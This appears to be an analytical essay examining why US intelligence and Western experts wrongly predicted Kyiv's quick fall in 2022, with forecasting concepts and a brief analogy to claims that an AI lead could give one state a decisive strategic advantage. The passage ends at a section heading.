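# The failed 2022 forecasts of Kyiv's fall and what they teach about predicting AI's military effects

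## What was predicted about Kyiv in February 2022 and what happened

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and sent a large part of its army toward the capital, Kyiv, a city of more than three million people. Many people in Western governments expected the city to fall almost at once. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer, told members of Congress in closed briefings on 2 and 3 February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, according to congressional sources cited in Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*. US officials told reporters it could fall in "a couple of days", BusinessLIVE (2022) reported on 6 February. US intelligence reports from around the time of the invasion estimated that the city would fall in perhaps a week, or two at the most, according to The Intercept (2022).

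Russian troops reached Kyiv's suburbs and fought there for about a month. About five weeks after the invasion began, they were withdrawing from the whole north of the country, and the Ukrainian government was still in Kyiv. Scholars disagree about how many outside experts had shared the officials' expectation. O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, says the expert community "grossly overestimated" Russia, while Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, finds that experts were far from a consensus that Russia would win quickly.

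### From the build-up to the withdrawal

Russia built up its forces over most of a year. In April 2021 it massed troops near Ukraine and called this a surprise readiness check. Later that year, units sent to Belarus for a large exercise, Zapad-21, stayed there with their ammunition, as Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner recount in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (2024). In December US officials counted 70,000 troops near the border and thought the number could reach 175,000. By 4 February 2022 Russia had 83 battalion tactical groups (combat units of about 750 soldiers each) in place, up from 60 two weeks earlier, according to a Washington Post report that Stars and Stripes (2022) carried.

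The United States warned forcefully of an invasion, but the dates it gave were slightly early. US officials thought an attack on 20 January was likely, and President Joe Biden then told allies that it could come on 16 February. WHYY's *U.S. ramps up Ukraine warning, says Russia may invade in days* (2022) reported that on 11 February the White House told Americans in Ukraine to leave within 48 hours, while admitting that it did not know whether President Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Just under a week before the invasion, Biden said he was "convinced" it was coming.

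The first missiles struck at about five in the morning on 24 February. About 34 helicopters then flew two to three hundred Russian airborne soldiers to Hostomel airport, ten kilometres northwest of Kyiv. According to a reconstruction by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Russia planned to fly in up to four thousand more, arrest the government within two or three days and install a friendly one. The soldiers held the airfield by one in the afternoon, but the transport planes turned back.

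After three days the Russian column west of the Dnipro, the river that divides Kyiv, had got no farther than the Irpin, a small river at the city's edge. The column to the east was stuck at Chernihiv, more than a hundred kilometres from Kyiv. For the next three weeks Russian units tried to cross the Irpin at one point after another. They were short of supplies and hampered by floodwater the Ukrainians had released. A tank column reached the eastern outskirts on 9 March and ran into an ambush. The main assault in the west began on 11 March at Moshchun, a village of about eight hundred people. By 21 March the fighting there was over and the Russians were back across the Irpin.

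On 29 March Russia announced that it would "drastically reduce" its assault. Some US officials did not believe it and wrongly expected Russia only to reposition its forces. The Modern War Institute dates the end of the battle to 2 April, 37 days after the invasion began, and the last Russian departure from the Kyiv region to 6 April, 41 days after it began.

### What Russia did gain

Russian forces did better in the south than around Kyiv. As early as 25 February, Clark, Barros and Stepanenko (2022) judged the northern operations worse planned and less successful than those coming out of Crimea, the peninsula that Russia had annexed in 2014. They were writing in *Russia-Ukraine Warning Update* for the Institute for the Study of War, a research group that maps the fighting. Russian troops went on to take Kherson and, after a siege of several weeks, the port of Mariupol. They later gave up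 Kherson, the only regional capital they had captured since February 2022, as Eckel notes in *How Did Everybody Get The Ukraine Invasion Predictions So Wrong?*, a look back one year after the invasion.

Russia held about 7% of Ukraine before the invasion and about 25% in March 2022, according to bne IntelliNews. That peak somewhat overstates Russian control, because the area counted, about 160,000 square kilometres, includes land that Russian troops "controlled, or were advancing on", according to The Economist's *A year of war in Ukraine, in maps*. Institute for the Study of War figures, reported by 112.ua, put Russia's share at 26.16% at the peak, 20.21% at the end of April and 17.84% at the end of 2022, after which it rose slowly to 19.32% at the end of 2025. *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the gain at about 75,000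 square kilometres, or 12% of the country, excluding land Russia already held before 2022. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, June 10, 2026* gives the same 12%.

The forecasts were only partly wrong. Gustafson and colleagues cite US analysts who expected Russia to make "substantial gains" and thought that Kyiv "could easily fall". They were right about the gains, since Russia took a large part of the south and east and has kept most of it. But Russia did not take Kyiv or unseat the government, in days or in weeks.

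### Three separate questions

People arguing about the 2022 forecasts often conflate three questions: whether Russia would invade, whether Kyiv would fall quickly, and who would eventually win the war. Forecasters who did well on one did badly on another.

US and British intelligence correctly predicted the invasion. Gustafson and colleagues treat the case as a clear success of warning, and a welcome one in a literature that mostly studies failures. But the US agencies wrongly predicted that Kyiv would fall. French military intelligence made nearly the opposite error. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that the French services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to come at a "monstrous cost" and had thought that Russia had other options. They were right about how difficult the conquest would be, but they misjudged the invasion because they assumed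 that Putin shared their estimate.

The Ukrainian government made a similar mistake. Its analysts thought the Russian force to the north was too small to surround and capture Kyiv, and took it for a diversion from a main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where the two sides had been fighting since 2014. They were right that the force was too small, but it attacked Kyiv anyway.

Forecasters who expected Ukraine to collapse had more reason to predict an invasion than those who expected a long and costly war, which would have given Putin a reason to hold back. A correct prediction of the invasion is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understood the Ukrainian army, and may even be slight evidence that they did not.

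Philip Davies, a professor of intelligence studies in London, offers a plainer explanation in Eckel's article, which is that there were two lines of intelligence. The one about Russian intentions was very accurate. The other compared the two armies, and much of that comparison depended on skill and the willingness to fight, which satellite photographs do not show. The Polish defence analyst Konrad Muzyka called the US prediction of the invasion "spot-on" and admitted to having overestimated the Russian forces. Josep Borrell, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, had expected neither the war nor such effective resistance.

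It is still unclear who will win the war. Many of the officials who expected Kyiv to fall also expected Russia to have trouble afterward. The Intercept reported that the CIA was already planning covert help for a Ukrainian guerrilla war against the occupiers. Milley, whose February forecast was wrong, told Congress in April 2022 that the war could last "years", according to Fox News. In *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), published in The National Interest, the political scientist Peter Rutland argued that if the war ended then, future historians would call it a Russian victory because of the land Russia held. In early 2026, when the map looked similar, CSIS judged that Russia's gains fell well short of Moscow's aim of conquering Ukraine. The war was still going on in December 2026, when Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December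 3, 2026*, described an intensifying campaign of strikes against Kyiv.

### Terms for scoring a forecast

A *probability forecast* states how likely an event is as a number, so that anyone can score it afterwards. Someone could have made one on 23 February 2022 by writing, "There is a 90% chance that Russia will control Kyiv on 31 March." Milley's reported warning that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours was not a probability forecast, because "could fall" is compatible with both a 10% chance and a 90% chance, and the city's survival doesn't rule out either.

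Most of the forecasts about Kyiv were *conditional forecasts*, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. For example, The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* quotes a November 2021 forecast by CSIS scholars that Russian forces would likely "overrun Kiev in a matter of hours if they invaded". We can score these forecasts only because Russia did invade.

*Resolution criteria* are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened, such as "Kyiv has fallen if Russian troops hold the parliament building at noon on 31 March". Without them, forecasts about Kyiv are hard to score, because accounts of the same events differ. On 25 February, Clark and colleagues reported that Russian forces had entered Kyiv and isolated it on both banks of the river. The Modern War Institute, drawing on interviews and hindsight, says Russian forces never entered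 the city. It reports shooting in the streets on those first nights, cannot say for certain who was involved, and thinks much of it was Ukrainians firing on each other by mistake. The question "Will Russian troops enter Kyiv?" might well have resolved as yes on the second day of the war. The forecasts also named different events. The assessment in Stars and Stripes was about decapitating the government within two days. An invader might manage that without holding the city, and it might not end the war.

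The *Brier score* turns a probability forecast into a mark. It is the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Kyiv did not fall, so the imaginary forecaster who gave its fall a 90% chance scores $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$. A forecast of 60% would have scored 0.36, and 10% would have scored 0.01. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

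Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so announcing a higher or lower number makes the expected score worse.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy happen. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, which limits what anyone can conclude from Kyiv, especially because the battle was close. The Modern War Institute judged that Russia came very near to its goal, and that seizing Hostomel airport faster would very likely have put Russian troops in the heart of the city within days. If that is right, a 60% forecast of Kyiv's fall may have been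 reasonable, though a forecast of near certainty is harder to defend.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. Rutland cites Richard Ned Lebow of King's College London as saying that since 1945, the country that started the war has lost 80% of the time. That base rate for losing wars would have been useful in February 2022, but it does not give the chance that an attacker takes a capital in the first week. Estimating that chance would require another set of cases and an argument about which cases belong in it.

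The last distinction is between *military capability*, which is what a force has and could in principle do, and *military effectiveness*, which is how much fighting power it gets out of its people and equipment against a given opponent. In the air war, for example, Russia committed about 500 fighter aircraft against Ukraine's 69, and in mid-March it was flying some 200 sorties a day to Ukraine's ten, by the Modern War Institute's figures. Yet the Ukrainian air force kept flying, and together with ground-based air defences it stopped Russian aircraft from giving the attack on Kyiv steady support. Renz adds that military power is not absolute and that what works in one war may fail in the next, so even a better inventory of the Russian army would not have let anyone predict how a war with Ukraine would go.

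### The same inference about AI

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, whatever they did. A state that can beat its rivals only by taking ruinous losses, or only if they blunder, does not have one.

Some people who study artificial intelligence argue that it could give one state such an advantage, because a lead in AI might grow faster than anyone else could close it. They reason as the Kyiv forecasters did, inferring a fast and complete victory from one side's measurable lead.

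Russia began the 2022 invasion with a force ratio (its troops divided by the defender's, in a stated area) of 12:1 in the north, according to Gustafson and colleagues. The ratio depends on who counts as a defender. The Modern War Institute estimates that about fifty thousand Russians attacked Kyiv, which is at least 10:1 against the three to five thousand regular soldiers there, but a little under 3:1 against the highest estimate of all defenders, including police and armed volunteers. Russia was well ahead on any of these counts, but forecasters were wrong to infer a quick victory from that lead.

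The analysts of 2022 counted battalions and aircraft and inferred from Russia's lead that Kyiv would fall. A forecast that a lead in AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage would make the same kind of inference from counts of chips, models or automated researchers. Such inferences are sometimes right, so the claim about AI could still be true. In January 2022 The Economist suggested that Russia might drive to Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003, and the battle for Baghdad, as The Bulwark points out, lasted six days. But a measured lead is not enough evidence on its own, and the forecast about AI claims much more than the forecasts about Kyiv did. Those concerned one city and one opponent, while a decisive strategic advantage has to hold against every rival and every countermeasure, including those nobody has thought of when the forecast is made.

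## Published expert assessments before the invasion

Intelligence agencies keep most of their forecasts secret, but outside experts published theirs, so those can be checked. The fullest check so far is a September 2024 CSIS study in which two historians of war, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, accuse the expert community of grossly overestimating the Russian military. They collected 181 pieces of analysis, mostly think-tank reports and articles in large news outlets, and sorted them by their views on the Russian military, the Ukrainian military and a full-scale war between the two. They then held three workshops on the results with intelligence analysts, military historians and former officials.

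Cohen and O'Brien concluded that ten to twenty analysts dominated the public debate. News outlets quoted them constantly, and governments and intelligence agencies asked them for briefings. Most worked at research institutes, had degrees in political science and studied the Russian military. Almost none specialized in Ukraine, and major think tanks published fewer than five reports that looked at a possible war from the Ukrainian side. Cohen and O'Brien found that the group largely agreed that Russia would win quickly, and they were struck by how sure its members sounded.

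### A double standard

Cohen and O'Brien sorted the analysts' evidence into five groups: numerical, qualitative, doctrinal, experiential, and political and social. In all five, they found that analysts credited Russia with strengths that those analysts overlooked or discounted in Ukraine.

The double standard on troop numbers concerned how much territory each side had to cover. A RAND commentary of January 2022 argued that Ukraine had nowhere near enough troops to defend every possible line of attack. But Russia had to cover the same territory, and one of the most detailed prewar counts put its strike force at 100,000 at most, while the Ukrainian army had about 150,000. Being spread thin is a bigger problem for a defender, because an attacker can choose where to concentrate, as Russia did north of Kyiv. Still, analysts often asserted that Russia had enough troops to conquer eastern Ukraine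 but didn't show how many it would need.

Both armies had reformed since 2014. Analysts accepted that Russia now had well-trained professional soldiers, though they seem to have relied largely on Russian claims. Ukraine had set up five new artillery brigades by 2019 and built the second-largest artillery force in Europe, after Russia's. One prewar comparison still described Ukraine's military as understaffed, poorly supplied and inexperienced in mobile warfare.

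Analysts also admired Russia's military doctrine, its official ideas about how to fight, and called Russia a "trendsetter" in the field. They gave Ukraine little credit for adopting NATO's methods, though Ukrainian troops arguably went on to show more initiative than Russian troops.

The clearest case is combat experience. Analysts emphasized Russia's intervention in Syria, where its air force flew about 9,000 sorties but Syrians did most of the fighting on the ground. They gave little weight to Ukraine's eight years of war in the Donbas, which was much more like the coming invasion. Some even counted the Donbas as valuable practice for the Russians, though it was practice for the Ukrainians too. Russia had taken no significant ground there since 2015, although it may not have been trying to.

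Analysts often brought up corruption in Ukraine but rarely in Russia. The Economist mentioned Russian corruption in a glowing 2020 article on the country's forces, but mostly as a problem of the past, even though Russian prosecutors had announced charges against 2,800 military officials the year before.

Some of this imbalance arose because Russia was harder to study. Renz points out that corruption and morale are hard to measure anywhere, and especially in Russia, where Western researchers can hardly do fieldwork any more. Ukraine's problems were easier to see. But poor access to Russia should also have made analysts less certain about it, and Cohen and O'Brien found little sign that it did.

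### Renz's reply

Renz, who studies the Russian military at the University of Nottingham, instead blames politicians, generals and pundits for the exaggerated picture of Russia. She was writing a year before the CSIS study, in response to shorter pieces from 2022 in which Cohen, O'Brien and others had already made the same accusation as the study. She says the politicians, generals and pundits had ignored the Russian army for years, then were alarmed in 2014 when it took Crimea almost without a fight. In January of that year the NATO Defense College held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?" and concluded that it mattered much less than it used to. By June a retired general was telling the British Parliament that Russia was "some years ahead" of the West in its ability to mount large conventional operations.

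Some specialists warned against overestimating Russia's military. Dmitry Gorenburg, an American analyst, wrote in 2014 that Crimea provided no evidence about whether Russia could run a complex operation with ground, air and naval forces against a capable enemy. Tor Bukkvoll, a Norwegian analyst, warned in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become a greater danger than underestimating it. Others described poor logistics and morale among Russian troops in the Donbas. Renz thinks politicians ignored these assessments because the image of a powerful Russia helped the case for spending more on conventional forces.

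The CSIS study partly supports her on this point. In its foreword, the historian Hew Strachan concedes that academic work on the Russian military was more nuanced but had little impact. His footnote, in the excerpts reprinted by the American security institute NIPP, lists a 2018 book by Renz as an example.

She also supports with examples her view that assessing an army differs from predicting a war. Bad morale did not stop Russia in Crimea or Syria, but it did real damage in 2022. She compares this with the fall of the Soviet Union. Scholars had documented many of the Soviet system's flaws, but knowing about them was very different from foreseeing the collapse.

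This is a fair point, but if nobody can predict a war from an assessment of the Russian army, then analysts weren't justified in predicting a Ukrainian defeat either. It therefore matters a lot whether they predicted one.

### Did specialists predict a quick victory?

Renz looked at subject experts who had discussed how a war might go and says that none of them confidently predicted a Russian victory within days or weeks. She defines a subject expert as someone who knows Russia, speaks the language and has a record of research on its military, in most cases from before 2014. Her definition excludes journalists and occasional commentators.

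The clearest counterexample is CSIS's *Moscow’s Continuing Ukrainian Buildup*, published by Seth Jones, Michelle Macander and Joseph Bermudez on 17 November 2021. It forecast that if Russia invaded, its forces would likely "overrun Kiev in a matter of hours", though the three thought it unclear whether Russia would invade. It was still a very bad forecast, since those forces included units stationed about 160 miles from the Ukrainian border. But Jones's most recent book was about irregular warfare, Macander was a military fellow, and Bermudez analysed satellite imagery and held a post on Korea, so Renz could reasonably say that none of them fits her definition.

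The Financial Times reported on 30 December 2021 that Russia's superiority would let it "overrun Ukraine's army in weeks" by attacking on several fronts. The newspaper attributed this to an analyst, but "weeks" is the reporter's paraphrase. In the direct quotation, the analyst said that Ukrainian troops in the east could be cut off and have to retreat. Cohen and O'Brien do not name the analyst in their text, and Strachan's footnote names only the reporter, Max Seddon, so it is hard to say whether the analyst was a specialist. Russia did attack on several fronts, as the forecast assumed.

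On 4 February 2022, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence institute in London, published an article saying that Russia could carry out heavy missile strikes. These could open the way for rapid armoured advances and the isolation of major cities. The article described what Russia could do but gave no date for these events.

Cohen and O'Brien also quote a prewar paper on five possible lines of attack. According to the paper, most assessments implied that Kyiv would be "enveloped within days" if Russia launched an all-out assault. Enveloped means surrounded, not captured, and a surrounded city can hold out for weeks, as Mariupol did. The forecast was still wrong, because Russia never surrounded Kyiv. The quoted sentence summarizes most assessments, so it is better evidence of a consensus than any one analyst's forecast.

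Michael Kofman is clearly a specialist. Renz quotes him as a voice of caution because he wrote before the invasion that it is hard to predict how an operation will end once it has begun. But two days before the invasion, he and Jeffrey Edmonds published a much less cautious article in Foreign Affairs, which argued that Ukraine was so vast that its "inferior force" could not practically mount an effective defence. (The CSIS study misdates the article to 2 March in one place.) This amounts to a prediction of defeat, though without a timetable.

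Renz's claim holds if read strictly. The people who said "hours" were not among the specialists she means, and one who clearly was expected defeat without saying how soon. Her broader claim, that few specialists took a quick Russian victory for granted, is harder to accept. In War on the Rocks' *Strange Debacle* (2022), the defence analyst Christopher Dougherty defends the experts against O'Brien. But he opens by saying that most defence analysts and Russia experts had expected Russia to defeat Ukraine's military quickly and force its government to surrender. Renz relies on this article several times. Since Dougherty concedes the point while defending the experts, it is probably true.

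Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish defeating Ukraine's army from holding the country. Specialists often predicted that an invasion would eventually go badly for Russia. Renz cites their warnings about logistics, morale, popular resistance and international isolation, and the British expert Keir Giles raised the possibility that a full invasion was "beyond reach". CSIS's *Russia’s Losing Hand in Ukraine*, written while the overthrow of the Ukrainian government was still hypothetical, warned that Ukrainian nationalism could become a formidable long-term problem for Moscow. These warnings were compatible with expecting Kyiv to fall within a week, and many analysts seem to have held both views. A January 2022 article, for example, said that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily and that the real question was which operation might bring lasting political gains.

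### Four excuses, at their best

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years scoring experts' political forecasts, found that experts whose forecasts fail often explain the failure away and keep the beliefs behind it. He called these explanations *belief system defences*. Experts put their reputations at risk when they make confident forecasts, and these defences are a way to avoid the damage when the forecasts fail. Cohen and O'Brien apply four of Tetlock's kinds of defence to the analysts of 2022 and reject them all, though an explanation that protects an expert's reputation can still be true.

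The *exogenous shock* defence is that the forecast was sound until something unforeseeable upset it. Here the shock would be the extraordinary warning that the United States gave Ukraine, perhaps including details of the Russian plan, which let Ukraine disperse its aircraft in time. This could excuse a forecast made in November 2021, before most of the warnings, but hardly one made in February 2022, when they were widely reported. Cohen and O'Brien note that the experts did not change their forecasts in response. They add that the attack seems to have surprised Ukrainian forces in the south anyway, and that a warning doesn't explain how well Ukrainian troops fought around Kyiv.

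Analysts who use the *close-call* defence ("I was almost right") point to the fight for Hostomel airport. The Modern War Institute's judgement that Russia came very near to its goal gives them some support. Cohen and O'Brien answer that a Russian column driving into a city full of armed defenders might have done no better than the one at Mariupol, and that one can just as easily imagine luck going Ukraine's way. They call the analysts "simply wrong". That is too harsh on anyone who thought Kyiv's fall only somewhat more likely than not, but not on those who predicted that the city would fall within hours.

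Forecasters can fairly blame a failed forecast on the unpredictability of war only if they acknowledged beforehand that the unlikely outcome could happen. Nobody can refute this defence for a single war, because events with a 10% chance do occur one time in ten. Cohen and O'Brien complain that analysts wrote about the war as if it were a large construction project, with some risk of delay but little doubt about the result. Kofman did say that the end would be hard to predict, so he has a better claim to this defence than most.

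The last defence, which Cohen and O'Brien call *"I made the right mistake"*, is that the Russian army should have won, but Putin and his security service spoiled the plan. Dougherty's article in War on the Rocks makes the best case for it, drawing on a discussion with two Russia experts and a military historian. The initial plan did not match Russia's own strategy, doctrine, exercises or past operations, and it did not put a single commander in charge. An analyst who had studied how the Russian army meant to fight could hardly have expected it to fight this way.

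Cohen and O'Brien reply that the Russian army was responsible for its own bad logistics and for tactics that exposed its columns to ambush. They have seen no evidence that the general staff objected to the plan. They also point out that many analysts counted an attack from several directions among Russia's advantages before the war and later called it a blunder.

Tetlock himself used the name differently, to mean admitting a mistake but defending it as the safer one to make. Analysts have used that defence too. Renz quotes Dougherty's argument that overestimating an enemy wastes resources, while underestimating one leads to catastrophe. This may be good advice for a country deciding how much to spend on its own army, but it is bad advice for one deciding whether to arm a weaker friend. The RAND commentary that found Ukraine short of troops also called the military balance hopelessly lopsided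 and any American aid in the coming weeks largely irrelevant to the outcome. Cohen and O'Brien believe this kind of pessimism denied Ukraine weapons it could have used. Renz says this is difficult to verify, and it is, because Western governments had other reasons to hesitate.

### Groupthink, mirror-imaging or neglect

Cohen and O'Brien attribute much of the failure to *groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when members of a close-knit group value agreement so much that they stop testing their ideas. The analysts cited one another approvingly and depended on a few leading figures for their careers. The US Department of Defense, which had an interest in a strong Russia, funded much of their research.

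All of this is plausible, but Cohen and O'Brien give no example of an analyst who kept quiet about doubts or suffered for voicing them. Agreement alone doesn't prove groupthink, because analysts who all start from the same yearbook of troops and tanks will tend to reach the same conclusion without any pressure. Even some Ukrainian officers, whose careers didn't depend on anyone in Washington, shared the pessimism. In December 2021 the New York Times ran an article headlined "Ukraine Commanders Say a Russian Invasion Would Overwhelm Them".

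Strachan puts more weight on *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that an opponent thinks and fights as you do. The evidence for this is better because it is in the analysts' own words. They expected Russia to open with "shock and awe", an American phrase for overwhelming an enemy at the start of a campaign, mainly from the air. The phrase describes what the United States did to Iraq in 2003 and has no basis in Russian doctrine. The Economist's comparison of Kyiv with Baghdad is another example. Analysts also expected the rest of the war to follow the American experience, with a quick conventional victory and then a long insurgency. Strachan says they did not allow for Ukraine using regular troops and irregular methods together from the first day.

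Neglect may explain as much as either. British officers who had trained Ukrainian troops sent reports home, but according to Strachan the government treated these as paperwork about defence relations and never used them to judge how well Ukraine might fight. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion*, an opinion piece in support of the CSIS study, adds that US agencies don't generally collect intelligence on friendly countries. It also recalls that American generals praised the Iraqi and Afghan armies they had trained, which then collapsed. The Americans overrated those two armies and underrated Ukraine's, so the problem was probably a general inability to judge *will to fight*, the readiness of soldiers, leaders and a population to go on resisting under attack, more than a prejudice against Ukraine.

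### The dissenters

Edward Luttwak, a well-known writer on strategy, repeatedly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine. Scott Alexander, who graded pundits on his blog Astral Codex Ten in the first days of the war, had seen nobody else make this case. But Luttwak also insisted that Putin was "not a fool" and so would not invade, and he called the intelligence community hysterical for expecting an invasion. Alexander gave him a C. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, foresaw the invasion but expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse within a week.

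Much like Luttwak, the Institute for the Study of War assessed the war soundly but misjudged Putin. Renz recounts that until January 2022 its analysts thought a full invasion unlikely because they believed that the risks and costs would be too great for Russia and that the Kremlin would see this.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI interviewed officers and officials in Ukraine in February 2022. Based on those interviews, Watling and Reynolds (2022) stated flatly in *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine* that Ukrainians would fight if Russia invaded, and they were right. They were less accurate about timing. They described a rapid seizure of the country as Moscow's second choice, in case political and economic pressure failed, but the invasion came nine days after they published.

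Soldiers who had advised or trained the Ukrainian army were also among the optimists. A footnote in the NIPP excerpts names two American generals, Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling, as considerably more optimistic than most analysts. Cohen and O'Brien quote no forecast from either general, so readers cannot check from the study how optimistic they were or what they got wrong. This is a pity, because the study recommends listening to people like them.

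### How much the study can prove

Cohen and O'Brien had reached their verdict before they built their database. Renz quotes a 2022 article in which Cohen already claimed that most professional scholars of the Russian military had "predicted a quick and decisive victory". Peter Rutland reports in The National Interest that critics accuse the two of wanting to discredit people who oppose full support for Ukraine. He also notes that neither is a specialist on Russia. Cohen and O'Brien may still be right, but these points make it important to know how they chose their sources, and they give no rule for it.

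Cohen and O'Brien's appendix lists outlets and the number of items from each think tank, but no titles. Of the 117 think-tank items, 60 come from three institutes in London, although their criticism is aimed largely at Washington. The sources run from February 2015 to the end of April 2022, so some of the writers already knew that Kyiv had held. Cohen and O'Brien never say how many of the 181 items predicted a quick Russian victory. They support their claim of "a remarkable degree of consensus" with quotations, and because they were looking back from 2024, they could choose the ones that had proved most wrong.

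Renz's article has similar problems. She chose her own sources too, says her list is not exhaustive, and belongs to the profession she is defending. Many of her best quotations date from 2014 to 2019 and concern hybrid warfare or military reform in general, so they show that specialists knew about Russia's weaknesses, but not that those specialists expected Ukraine to hold out.

The quotations and Dougherty's concession together make it fairly certain that experts usually expected a quick Russian victory. Their reasons are much less certain. No one can use a Brier score to measure how badly they did, because hardly any of them gave a probability.

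Cohen and O'Brien recommend bringing in generalists and other kinds of specialists, teaching analysts more history, rewarding disagreement, and keeping a record of who got what wrong. They have little evidence that historians would have done better. In an appendix, they argue that observers judged the Russian navy before its defeat by Japan in 1905, and the Italian forces before the Second World War, more soberly than analysts judged Russia in 2022, but they picked those cases themselves. The case for keeping a record is stronger, but it would work only if analysts stated probabilities, dates and resolution criteria in advance, which Cohen and O'Brien do not call for.

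The surprise of 2022 did not make experts much more modest either. Rutland cites a January 2023 poll in which Foreign Affairs asked 73 experts whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. Their answers ranged widely, but 44 rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher.

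## Intelligence estimates and official statements

The US agencies' estimates of how long Kyiv would hold remain secret. The public knows about them from people who heard them, or heard about them, and those people give different numbers.

Milley's estimate that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours is the best-known forecast. Fox News got it from several unnamed congressional sources, who also said he had estimated that a full-scale invasion could kill 15,000 Ukrainian troops and 4,000 Russians. Milley seems to have expected the Ukrainians to fight hard and lose, because an army that fled would not lose 15,000 soldiers. His figure for Russian deaths soon looked too low. Two weeks into the war, Fox News cited a Pentagon estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 Russian dead, and Russia hadn't taken Kyiv.

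Other officials gave slightly longer estimates. Newsweek's *U.S. Expects Kyiv to Fall in Days* (2022) reported that on the day of the invasion, three officials expected Kyiv to fall within 96 hours and Ukraine's leadership to follow in about a week. CNN's *U.S. Intel Launches Review Into Ukraine, Afghanistan Failings* (2022) put the prevailing estimate at three to four days. An Associated Press report in the North State Journal gave an estimate of a few weeks, but for the fall of the whole country. None of these estimates included a probability.

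The best evidence for the short estimate is a senator's public statement. On 10 May 2022, Senator Angus King of Maine questioned Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 117-960*, King said witnesses had told both the Armed Services Committee and the Intelligence Committee that Kyiv would fall in three or four days and that the war would last two weeks.

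Berrier did not dispute the numbers. He answered that the agencies had judged Ukraine's capacity to fight, and that no assessment had said the Ukrainians lacked the will. King replied that no assessment had said they had it, either, and called the forecast grossly wrong. "Grossly wrong but not a question of will to fight," said Berrier. Moments later he said the agencies had done "a great job on this issue", and King asked how he could say that. CNN played only this last part, so its viewers saw a general denying an obvious mistake, although the full record shows he had just admitted it.

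*The CIA Thought Putin Would Quickly Conquer Ukraine*, an Intercept article whose sources are all unnamed, reports that CIA officials told Biden the best he could expect was a guerrilla war by the remnants of a defeated army. It also reports that the agency acted on this forecast by withdrawing some of its people from Ukraine, including former special operations soldiers on contract, though one official called the withdrawal only partial. Because withdrawing people has drawbacks, it is better evidence of what the agency believed than a remark in a briefing. But it doesn't show how confident the agency was, since a careful agency might also withdraw people from a city with a one-in-five chance of falling.

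### Why the agencies got the invasion right and the battle wrong

An invasion takes months of preparation, and satellites can photograph most of it. New York Times reporter David Sanger told CNN that the United States is very good at "counting things", and that intercepted Russian conversations had helped it predict the timing.

Putin's decision was harder to observe than his troops. CIA director William Burns returned from Moscow in November 2021 believing that Putin had already decided to attack, according to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a history of American intelligence sharing published by the US Army War College. But officials told The Intercept (2022) that the CIA was still reporting in January 2022 that Putin had not decided.

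Officials disagree about why the agencies misjudged how Russian troops would fight. Berrier told the U.S. Senate hearing that the agencies had watched Russia's reforms and recent wars from the outside but had not seen the "hollow force." He mentioned its lack of non-commissioned officers, the sergeants who lead small units. Robert Ashley, who ran the DIA before him, told Merchant and Lee (2022), in *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong*, "We knew all of those things existed." He said the problems made each other worse once the army tried even simple operations.

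The Intercept's view is closer to Berrier's. A former senior official told it that there had been no reporting on corruption in the Russian system, and the article concludes that the United States relied too much on satellites and intercepts and needed more spies.

Ashley's account is more convincing. Russian prosecutors had announced corruption charges against thousands of military officials, so it was possible to learn about the problem without spies. Russia's leaders also misjudged their army, and spies close to them might have passed on the same errors. After the defeats of autumn 2022, Andrey Gurulyov, a former deputy commander of a Russian military district, blamed a system of lies "top to bottom".

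If Ashley is right, the analysts knew many of the relevant facts but not how much weight to give them. Sue Gordon, formerly the second-ranking US intelligence official, suspects that they relied too much on counting Russia's weapons. Some people familiar with the assessments told Merchant and Lee that Russia's extensive arms exports had made it seem to have many more missile systems and aircraft ready to use than it did. They also pointed out that Russia had not directly fought a major land war since the 1980s, so many of its claimed capabilities were untested.

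The agencies seem to have known less about Ukraine than about Russia, which would have made the battle hard to forecast well. American and Ukrainian services had worked together since soon after 2014, but Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, told the May hearing that the agencies probably had more insight into the Russian side than the Ukrainian one. Berrier said they had been "really focused on the Russian forces".

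Twardy (2022), in *State Department & Intelligence*, quotes a CNN report that only the State Department's small intelligence bureau appears to have foreseen how effective Ukrainian resistance would be. The bureau had also led the dissent in 2002, when most agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Its assessment of Ukraine suggests that a better forecast was possible on the available evidence. But the United States has eighteen intelligence agencies, and when they disagree, one is likely to be right whatever happens. It is also unclear whether the bureau expected Kyiv to hold or just to fall more slowly.

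### Can anyone estimate will to fight?

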